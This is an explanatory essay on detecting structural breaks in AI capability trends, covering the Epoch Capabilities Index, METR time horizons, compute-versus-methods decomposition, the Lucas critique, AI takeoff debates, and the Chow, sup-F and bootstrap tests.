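# Structural breaks in AI capability trends when research teams or methods change

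## What a capability trend measures and what it means for one to break

A capability trend is a line or curve that researchers fit to the measured performance of AI models against their release dates. Forecasters extend these trends to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, projected that sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month of working time.

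A forecast of this kind assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it in the same way. But that progress came from particular research teams, training methods, budgets and hardware, and any of these can change permanently. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, after which a model fitted to the earlier data no longer describes the later data. The break date is when the change happens, and a regime is a period in which one set of trend parameters holds. AI has at least one good candidate for a break, in 2024, when progress on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models.

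Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts problems and receives a score for each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A year later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can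 track* that all major general-purpose models used the technique.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most capability trends are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over long periods because models tend to reach the maximum score within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Before then, the benchmark may be so hard that weak models all get similar scores. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

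That example comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who got round the problem by stitching benchmarks together. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for one set of numbers that would account for all of them. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The core of it is one formula:

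score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the first, and about 13 on the second.

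The fitting procedure estimates every C, D and α together, using only benchmark scores. It does not use release dates or compute, so if the resulting capabilities rise in a straight line over time, that trend is not built into the method.

The data don't determine the scale's unit or zero point, however. Doubling every α and halving every C and D leaves α(C − D) unchanged for every pair of model and benchmark, so the predicted scores don't change. Adding 50 to every C and D doesn't change them either. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale themselves. Ho and colleagues gave one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index is instead scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points, so the paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year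 becomes roughly 13 points a year.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that absolute slopes are meaningless and that only relative changes in slope show whether progress has sped up. Studies of breaks therefore usually report a slope ratio, the rate of progress after the break divided by the rate before it, which is the same in any of these units.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The index can also move because developers shift their effort from one kind of task to another, depending on which benchmarks it includes.

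### Anthropic's version, the AECI

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. It first appeared in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, where the changelog describes it as an "internal fork of ECI". According to AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the AECI uses the same method as the ECI, but its data include Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

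The AECI mainly adds coverage of models that the public has never seen. METR used it in an investigation of Anthropic's research, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes internal Anthropic models that had finished training only that summer and autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

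Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's index, the AECI. Anthropic published the scores in the Mythos card only as a plot, so AB Statistical Consulting had to read the values off it. It is also unclear why the AECI and the ECI sometimes disagree. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the AECI contains more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own, while mathematics drives more of the ECI at the top end. Each index has its own data and its own arbitrary scale, so a score of 155 on one is not equivalent to 155 on the other.

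### The time horizon

METR's measure does have a natural unit, which is human working time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, from one-second choices to projects of many hours, and timed skilled people on most of them (for some of the longer ones they had to estimate). They then let each model try each task about eight times and fitted this curve:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

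The function has the same form as in the ECI, but uses t, the time a person needs for the task, instead of an inferred difficulty. Fitting it gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. With natural logarithms, it equals h × 4^(−1/β), so a model whose success falls off gradually with task length (a small β) has a wide gap between its two horizons. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap can be wider. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The choice of threshold greatly affects what a model seems able to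 do but has little effect on the trend, at least in the original data, where the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon because horizons grow by multiplication, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The first few years would look flat on an ordinary axis. Every doubling takes up the same height on a logarithmic axis, so exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, appears as a straight line. A slope ratio of 2 means that the doubling time has halved.

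The two scales are closely related. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the horizon from their capability scores quite well (R² = 0.85), and when Epoch AI launched the ECI, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from the effective altruism community, concludes from this that the straight ECI line and the steeply rising time horizon are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis", and that neither is a true measure of capability. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI has become twice as capable. It has less force against claims about breaks, for a reason that depends on what a break looks like.

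### Record-setters, a line and a break

After scoring every model, the analyst usually discards most of the models and keeps a frontier series, which contains only those that set a new record when released. In Epoch AI's table, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April 2026 but is excluded because GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 the month before. This filter keeps small and cheap models from lowering the trend, but it leaves very little data. One of Epoch AI's analyses began with 149 models and ended with 17 points. The analyst then fits a line to the remaining points, y = a + bt, where t is the release date, b the rate of progress and a the starting level.

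A break adds two terms to the line:

y = a + bt + d·1(t ≥ τ) + c·(t − τ)·1(t ≥ τ) + error

The break date is τ. The expression 1(t ≥ τ) equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on, so the two new terms have no effect before the break. The term with d is a level shift, a one-off jump after which progress resumes at the old rate. The term with c is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress from b to b + c. The slope ratio is (b + c)/b. A real break can include both a level shift and a slope change.

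It matters a lot whether a break is a jump in the level or a change in the rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and stands at 100 on the break date. In one case, it jumps by 4 points and then keeps rising by 10 points a year (d = 4, c = 0). In the other, it doesn't jump, but its rate doubles to 20 points a year (d = 0, c = 10).

| Time since the break | No break | Level shift of 4 points | Slope doubles |
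|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 102.5 | 106.5 | 105 |
| 6 months | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 12 months | 110 | 114 | 120 |
| 24 months | 120 | 124 | 140 |

After six months, the level shift and the doubled slope are only 1 point apart. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent record-setting models extend about 3 points either way, so one or two new models could not show which had occurred. After two years the gap is 16 points, large enough to tell them apart, but a forecaster may need an answer sooner. If the milestone is a score of 160, the old trend reaches it in 6 years, the level shift reaches it less than 5 months earlier, and the doubled slope reaches it in 3 years.

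The choice of equation can also limit which kinds of break an analysis can find. In its analysis of the 17 points, Epoch AI fitted two line segments and required them to meet at the break date, which sets d to zero. If the trend actually jumped, this fit can only account for the jump by changing the slope. One of the candidate models in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows for a jump as well as a new slope.

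### What can pass for a break

A smooth acceleration has no break date. In the curve y = a + bt + qt², with q above zero, the rate of progress rises a little every month, whereas after a slope change it stays at its new value. Forecasts from the two soon diverge, and some accelerating curves, such as the hyperbola, reach infinity at a finite date. But smooth acceleration and a slope change can be hard to tell apart in past data. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve in 2026 and found that several accelerating curves predicted well on any individual measure of progress that had sped up.

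Rescaling the vertical axis smoothly, for example by taking logarithms, can turn a smooth curve into a straight line or the reverse, but it cannot remove a jump or a sharp corner. At a corner, it multiplies the slopes on both sides by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Doubts about the axis therefore weaken a claim of smooth acceleration more than a claim of a sharp break. However, 17 noisy points seldom show whether a corner is sharp.

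An outlier is a single model that lies off the trend line even though the process behind the series has not changed. In the equation, it belongs to the error term. When Kwa and colleagues wrote their paper, o3 lay well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and they took this as a sign that progress might have sped up since 2024. One model was not enough to tell whether it was an exception or an early member of a new regime. The problem is worse in frontier series, because a model that scores high by chance sets a record that stands until another model beats it, so the chart shows a jump followed by a pause.

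The test used to measure a trend can also change. In January 2026, METR moved to a new version of its test suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

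Mixing results from the old and new test suites would have been worse. Between o3 and GPT-5, released four months apart in 2025, the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.5 on the old suite and 1.8 on the new one. Comparing o3's old value with GPT-5's new one would have given a factor of 2.3, much of it due to the change of test. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite to avoid this mixing in the recent data. The trend line back to 2019 still mixes the two suites, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 keep their old values.

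## Why a trend depends on who does the research and how

A capability trend can rise because developers train models with more compute or because they find better ways to use it. Ho and colleagues separated these two causes with a formula that relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the model's methods, including its data. This b is not the slope b of a fitted trend line. If two models have the same b, the one with more compute is more capable. A model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

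As long as k stays fixed, the rate of progress is

slope of the trend = k × (yearly rise in ln F) + (yearly rise in b)

When developers multiply their training compute by the same factor every year, ln F goes up by the same amount every year. Exponential growth in compute therefore gives straight-line growth in capability.

### Splitting the slope

The central estimate of k is 0.168. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Using the upper figure, compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 capability units a year. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models. The sum is 0.57 units a year, close to the 0.55 they observed.

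This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers computed b as the part of a model's capability that compute does not explain. Adding the two parts back together was therefore bound to give roughly the observed total. The useful result is that each part accounts for about half of that total.

Suppose laboratories started to improve their methods twice as fast. The contribution of methods would rise from 0.30 to 0.59 units a year and compute would still contribute 0.27, so the new slope would be 0.86, a slope ratio of only 1.5. Methods would have to improve almost three times as fast as before to double the slope on their own. If methods kept improving at their original rate but compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, the slope would fall to 0.41.

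Estimating k is hard because compute and methods have improved together. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The table gives their estimates and what these imply if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Compute's contribution | Methods' contribution (95% interval) | Slope ratio if methods improve twice as fast |
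|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 1.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 1.7 |

The uncertainty is much greater for algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods, measured as the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Each year, this requirement falls by a factor of exp(rise in b / k). The central estimates give exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's plain-language account of the work. But k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it have large effects. Estimates across the three families range from 1x a year, meaning no progress, to 50x. The 50x estimate comes from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that family's low k but had no strong reason to exclude it.

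A new method might also change k. If it raised k from 0.168 to 0.20, each fivefold increase in compute would add about 0.05 units more than before, and the trend would steepen even if b kept rising at the same yearly rate. The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that methods might improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they didn't have enough data to check.

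b also includes the effects of things other than clever ideas. F counts only the compute of the final training run, so a model that learned from a larger model's outputs benefits from compute that F omits. The researchers excluded such models from this part of their analysis. Benchmark scores also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering, and b includes any gain from that too.

The most capable models don't always use the best methods. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b at each date, their central estimate of algorithmic progress rose from 6x to 9x a year. Some good methods therefore seem to appear first in models that set no capability record. If the inventors of such a method get more compute, or a richer lab copies them, the frontier can jump without a new discovery.

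### What makes methods improve

Better methods come out of research, and economists often describe research with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. It helps to write the quality of methods as A = exp(b/k), so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given capability. A standard form is then

growth rate of A = s × (pN)^λ × E^μ × A^(−φ)

Here N is the number of researchers, p is their average productivity, E is the compute they have for experiments, and s is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and μ determines how much experiment compute matters. The last factor allows for ideas getting harder to find. If φ is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder.

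When φ is above zero and the inputs stay constant, progress in methods slows. The trend stays straight only if inputs grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. So a forecaster who extends the line is also assuming that laboratories will keep expanding their research at about the old pace, or that something else will make up for the shortfall.

Suppose, for example, that b has been rising by 0.30 units a year. Laboratories then double their effective research input overnight, after allowing for duplicated work, and afterwards expand it at the old rate. At first, b rises at 0.60 units a year, but the easier ideas run out sooner. With φ = 1, half of the extra speed is gone in under three months, and the lasting gain is 0.12 units, or about 3 ECI points. With φ = 0.3, the extra speed takes about nine months to halve, and the lasting gain is about 9 points. Both cases end as level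 shifts, although the second could easily be mistaken for a slope change during its first year.

The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that hires many people at once. Raising N speeds up progress temporarily and ends in a level shift. For a lasting slope change, the laboratory would have to raise the team's annual growth rate. If new staff have to share the existing experiment compute, E stays the same and they add less output than they would with more chips. The equation still predicts some added output in that case, which may be too high if most of the work consists of large experiments.

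If a key group leaves, N may fall by only a few people while p falls a lot, because the group took unwritten knowledge with it. The laboratory's progress slows. If the laboratory then expands as it did before, its trend returns to the old slope but at a lower level. The field as a whole may lose much less, because researchers who join a competitor still count towards the field's N. If the competitor sets the next record, the frontier series may not show the loss at all.

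A new method usually raises b once in each laboratory that adopts it, which produces a level shift spread over the months that adoption takes. The slope can also change if the method raises k, or if it opens a line of work in which nobody has yet made the easy improvements. In the second case, progress is faster only until those improvements run out. Reasoning models could have had any of these effects, which is partly why the 2024 break is hard to interpret.

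AI systems that do part of the research raise p or act as extra researchers. If they take over a fixed share of the work, the effect is like a single round of hiring. If their share keeps growing as the models improve, research input grows along with capability. That can steepen the trend's slope, and with strong enough feedback the slope would keep increasing.

### The Lucas critique

People choose how many researchers to hire and how much compute to buy, and they choose according to what they expect. Economists ran into the same problem with their models of the whole economy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), described the common structure of these models as follows:

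next period's economy = a function of (this period's economy, policy, θ, random shocks)

The parameters θ describe behaviour, such as how much households spend out of extra income. Economists estimated θ from past data, then held θ fixed while simulating other policies. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy, people learn to expect something else and behave differently, so θ changes. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

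One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. A supplier sees the price of its own goods go up but can't tell at once whether demand for them has risen or whether all prices have. It guesses that it is partly each and produces somewhat more. Output then depends on inflation that people did not expect:

output = normal output + γ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

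As long as average inflation stays the same, so does expected inflation, and there appears to be a stable trade-off in the data, with each extra point of inflation bringing γ more output. But if the government tries to exploit this by raising inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect the higher rate, the two inflation terms cancel, and output returns to normal. The statistician measured γ correctly, but the trade-off disappeared because it depended on people not expecting the policy.

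Treating θ as fixed can also make a policy look too weak. Earlier estimates of the effect of an investment tax credit implicitly assumed the credit was permanent. Lucas calculated that if firms instead expect the credit to be off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect is about 4.5 times the earlier figure, although he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower this somewhat.

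He thought the models were very good at short-term forecasting and would get better, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating them and adjusted the intercept after a run of errors in the same direction. But he showed that a model can forecast well in the short term and still be useless for long-run simulations. If θ drifts at random from period to period, next quarter's forecast can be accurate even though uncertainty grows without limit further into the future. Similarly, a capability trend that has correctly predicted several new models may not hold after laboratories change how they do research.

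The critique applies only partly to AI. In a footnote, Lucas wrote that shifts in production due to technological change are probably well described as a random walk, and so need not come from people adapting to policy. Some of the drift in b will be random in this way, since nobody knows when a good idea will turn up. The critique applies more directly to budgets, hiring and the choice of what to work on.

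It also applies to the decomposition. In the earlier example, the slope fell to 0.41 when compute grew only twofold a year, but that calculation kept the contribution of methods fixed. If laboratories could no longer gain capability by buying more chips, they would have a reason to move people and money into better methods, which would make b rise faster. They might also have fewer chips for experiments, which would make it rise more slowly. A forecaster can't tell from past values of k and b which effect would be larger, because laboratories chose their past mix of spending when compute was growing quickly.

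### Why a trend can outlive its methods

Trends have held up better than these arguments might suggest. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it. They deliberately chose the least favourable date to forecast from, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that later set a record in their data was a reasoning model. The line still underestimated the next year's progress only slightly, so it was a usable forecast despite the change in method. A year is a short test, though, because the error from a slope change grows with time.

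One explanation is that the overall trend is a sum of S-curves. An S-curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, as the gains from a single method often do. Suppose each new method eventually adds 0.1 capability units, takes about a year to do so, and arrives four months after the last one. Three methods a year then add 0.3 units a year, about what Ho and colleagues found for methods as a whole. The sum is close to a straight line because a new curve is always starting while an old one levels off.

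The combined trend from successive methods changes if one method adds much more capability than the rest, or if new methods start to arrive more or less often. A single method worth 0.3 units would add a year's normal progress from methods at once, causing a level shift. If new methods stopped arriving, those already in use would keep adding capability for up to a year. The break in the data could therefore appear many months after its cause, such as a cut in research staff.

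Competition also smooths the frontier trend, because when one laboratory has a bad year, a rival sets the next record. If one line of research stops producing gains, people and money move to whatever works better. Someone who studies one method closely may therefore predict a slowdown that doesn't happen, while a forecaster who knows nothing about the methods can benefit from the smoother trend.

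New methods keep arriving on schedule only if there are enough researchers, enough compute for experiments, and several laboratories ready to take over when one falls behind. Forecasters are right to give weight to a trend that has continued through many changes of method, but that trend may not have been through a large change in who does the research or how much research they can do.

### Trusting the line or the causes

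In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how to forecast in such a case. Their exchange was later collected in a book. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention helping others to make the next.

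Yudkowsky objected that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had held for decades while the thinking behind it was done by human brains, which ran at the same speed throughout. If much faster minds took over the design work, he argued, progress should speed up, however long the earlier trend had held. In the production function, this is a very large increase in p. In 2013, he contrasted the argument from past trends with the Lucas critique.

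Yudkowsky said he would trust a causal story over an extrapolation only if it went down to a deeper level of causes and the evidence was sufficiently lopsided. But the two sides can disagree about whether the evidence is lopsided, and in which direction. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score each man's predictions, finds that Hanson probably did a little better, although the verdict depends on how one weighs the topics. This is only modest evidence in favour of trends, because the predictions concern the period before AI does most of the research.

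Yudkowsky had a similar argument with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. Christiano expected progress to be smooth but eventually to accelerate. He thought AI systems would at some point double the overall speed of AI research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. His central claim was that a slightly worse system comes before any very powerful one, so people would see the acceleration as it built up.

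Yudkowsky replied that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, and grows without limit if it causes 1.001. He thought that self-improving AI systems could cross a similar threshold, with almost everything about the technology changing gradually while its effect on the rate of progress changed suddenly.

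Yudkowsky and Christiano also drew opposite lessons from AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from the company DeepMind. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend in computer Go with only a little new technology. Christiano answered that individual programmers had written the best Go programs until then, and that one should expect a jump when a large laboratory enters the field. To predict the jump, he would have wanted to know how playing strength depended on research spending. AlphaGo is therefore an example of a break caused by a change of research team, and one where Christiano, who was defending smooth progress, also needed a causal model.

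Christiano concluded that such jumps would become rare in AI as a whole, because people would already be investing very large sums in every promising approach. Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often come from places where few others are investing, as with the Wright brothers' aircraft. Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on how crowded a field is before a breakthrough. It also depends on whether early human-level systems will improve mainly by moving up existing curves or because new systems arrive on much steeper ones, a question posed in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*.

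Causal models do not always predict a jump, however. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, which is based on compute and the automation of human jobs. He estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take about three years. He forecast continuous progress, but at a far faster rate than any trend fitted to earlier data would suggest.

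Forecasts for the next year or two can't settle much of this, since both Christiano and Yudkowsky were inclined to extend straight-line trends over short periods. Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about technology, but they had trouble finding questions on which they clearly differed. He also suggested measuring progress by how fast the compute needed for a task falls, which is algorithmic progress as defined above. Yudkowsky agreed this would be interesting to measure but doubted it mattered for the outcome.

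Cases in which research inputs changed sharply at a known date would provide better evidence. Before seeing the results, a forecaster would write down a causal model, including the size and timing of the change it predicts in the trend, and later compare its errors with those of the old trend line. If the old line remained more accurate after large changes in staff, compute or automation, there would be little reason to prefer the causal model. The line's earlier accuracy would be a weaker reason to trust it if the model repeatedly predicted when and how much the trend changed. A sudden jump in a crowded, well-funded area of AI would support Yudkowsky's view, while a long, visible period in which AI made research two and then four times as fast would support Christiano's.

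## Tests that find and date a break

If a forecaster knows when a laboratory changed its methods and hasn't yet looked at the scores that followed, the obvious check is to compare one line fitted to the whole series with separate lines fitted before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since both could lie along the same line. To count as evidence of a break, the improvement has to be larger than noise alone would usually produce.

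Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out how to test this. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, students found the paper hard to follow, and the method spread after Franklin Fisher showed in 1970 that it was an ordinary F test. The test uses the residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the fitted line:

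F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/k] / [RSS₂/(n − 2k)]

RSS₁ comes from the single line and RSS₂ from the two lines together. There are n points, and each line has k coefficients (2 for a straight line, its starting level and slope). Neither F nor k refers to training compute. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is an estimate of the noise. Without a break, both reflect only noise, so F is usually not far from 1.

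If one line fitted to a series of 20 models leaves an RSS of 60 and two lines leave 36, then F = (24/2)/(36/16) = 5.33. When there is no break, and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, F exceeds 3.63 5% of the time. The chance of a value of at least 5.33 is (1 + 5.33/8)⁻⁸, or about 1.7%. A forecaster who chose the date beforehand would conclude that the trend had broken.

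The null hypothesis is that the level shift d and the slope change c in the break equation are both zero. A large F can result from a change in level, slope or both, so the analyst has to look at the two fitted lines to tell which.

Chow also covered the case in which the later period has too few points to fit a separate line. The analyst then tests whether the new observations fit the old regression. With a single new observation, this means checking whether it falls inside the old line's prediction interval. The test is useful when a new method has produced only one or two models, but the result depends heavily on the errors being normally distributed.

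Testing for a break at a date chosen for good reasons can still mislead. Economists have tested whether US monetary policy differed under different chairmen of the Federal Reserve, much like asking whether a laboratory's progress changed under a new research director. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result at such a date may reflect a change at another date. If a capability trend changed in December, a Chow test for a break in September will often be significant too.

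### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of the break. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating F at every eligible date and taking the largest value, now called sup-F. The analyst leaves out dates near either end, commonly the first and last 15% of the sample, because one of the two lines would be fitted to very few points. With 20 models, that means at least 3 on each side and 15 possible splits.

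The largest of 15 values needs a higher threshold than a single value, because noise could produce a large value at any of the 15 splits. The threshold doesn't need to be as high as it would for 15 independent values, since neighbouring splits divide the data in almost the same way. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how much higher it should be. The usual F distribution doesn't apply because the break date exists only if there is a break. In a series without one, the search picks the date where the noise looks most like a bend.

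The table's values for a searched date come from Andrews (2003), a corrigendum that fixed one set of errors in the original paper and used ten times as many simulations. Andrews gives the values for the Wald statistic, which in large samples is k times F, so the table lists half of each value.

| How the analyst chose the date | 10% bar | 5% bar | 1% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand, 20 points | 2.67 | 3.63 | 6.23 |
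| Searched, leaving out 15% at each end | 5.00 | 5.86 | 7.78 |
| Searched, leaving out 30% at each end | 4.31 | 5.17 | 7.05 |

An F statistic of 5.33 is significant at the 5% level if the analyst fixed the break date beforehand. If the analyst searched the middle 70% of the series for the date, the same F, from the same data and the same two lines, is significant at 10% but not at 5%. Interpolating between the 5% and 10% critical values gives a p-value of about 8% for the searched date, compared with 1.7% for the fixed date.

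An analyst who notices a bend in a chart at one release and runs a Chow test there has also searched for the break date. The analyst ruled out the other dates by eye, so the higher critical value applies even though they calculated only one F statistic. The same is often true of dates that seem to have an independent justification. If a model release became famous because scores jumped, its release date isn't independent of the scores.

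The last row of the table shows that with a narrower search, 5.33 is again significant at the 5% level, provided the best split lies in the middle of the series. An analyst who tries several amounts of trimming and reports the one that gives a significant result has also searched over trimming, which the 5% threshold does not account for.

### Why a time trend calls for a bootstrap

The critical values for a searched break date, such as 5.86, assume a large sample, but a short capability trend may have only 20 points. The critical value for a fixed date is 3.63 with 20 points and about 3.0 in a very large sample, so the correct value for a search over 20 points is probably also higher than 5.86.

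Andrews also assumed stationary explanatory variables, meaning variables that behave the same way throughout the sample, so that each tenth of the data adds about as much information on their coefficients as any other. Calendar time isn't stationary because it only increases. How much information a point adds about the slope depends on where it lies, and this changes the distribution of the largest F. The table has no row for a trend line, let alone one fitted to irregular release dates.

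A bootstrap gets round both problems by generating a bar for the series at hand. In the version that Boldea and Hall describe, the analyst goes through these steps:

1. Fit the single line, as if there were no break, and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1 on a coin toss, and add it back to the line. The result is an artificial series that has no break but has similar noise.
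3. Run the whole search on that series and record its largest F.
4. Repeat several hundred times or more. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as big as the real one.

The analyst has to repeat the full search on each artificial series. Testing only the original date would again give a p-value that isn't adjusted for the other dates searched.

Using a bootstrap instead of tabulated critical values can change whether a test finds a break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-coefficient model of US economic output on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, just above Andrews's 1% critical value of 26.72, with a p-value of 0.008. A bootstrap that kept the explanatory variables fixed gave a p-value of 0.106. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap, even where the tabulated values are valid.

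### Several breaks, and the uncertainty of the date

A long series can break more than once. In the standard approach, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998, the analyst first tests no breaks against one or more. If that test rejects the hypothesis of no breaks, the analyst tests one break against two, then two against three, and so on until a test fails to reject or the count reaches a maximum, commonly five. Each test adds a chance of a false positive, so Boldea and Hall suggest running each of five tests at the 1% level, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5%.

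Five breaks would divide 20 models into six groups of three or four, far too few to fit a reliable line to each. In most AI series, analysts can realistically look for only one break, or perhaps two. If a long series has two breaks, a search for one will tend to find one of them, and the analyst can then split the data there and test each part again. Hansen suggests that forecasters do this on the later part each time, since they mainly need the most recent break.

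The estimated break date is the split with the smallest RSS₂, which is also the split with the largest F. Bai derived a confidence interval for it. If the break is a simple jump in level, the 90% interval extends roughly

7.7 × (standard deviation of the noise / size of the jump)²

observations either way. A jump twice as large as the typical noise can be dated to within about two models. If the jump is only as large as the noise, the interval reaches about eight models either way and covers most of a 17-model series.

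Waiting for more releases doesn't help much to date a break. New models make the trend line after the break more certain, but only models released around the break show when the trend changed. The date would be more certain if models had been released more often at that time.

Bai's intervals also tend to be too narrow when the break is small or moderate. Hansen compared them with an alternative by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller. For output, the estimated date was the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, and the alternative ran from 1981 to 2011, the end of the data. For the fall in output volatility, Bai's interval covered three quarters of 1983, while the alternative ran from 1980 to 1993. Hansen wasn't sure whether the wider intervals were too wide. In AI, people may want to attribute a break to one of several models released in the same season, and even Bai's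 intervals will often be too wide for that.

### Scoring, monitoring and assigning probabilities

Segmented regression fits lines that change slope at one or more estimated dates, usually with the segments joined. A common way to choose the number of segments is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + q ln n

Here q is the number of estimated parameters, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest BIC. Each added parameter carries a penalty of ln n, so it lowers BIC only if it improves the fit term by more than that. Epoch AI used BIC to choose between a straight line and a bent line for one of the eight curves it compared in 2026.

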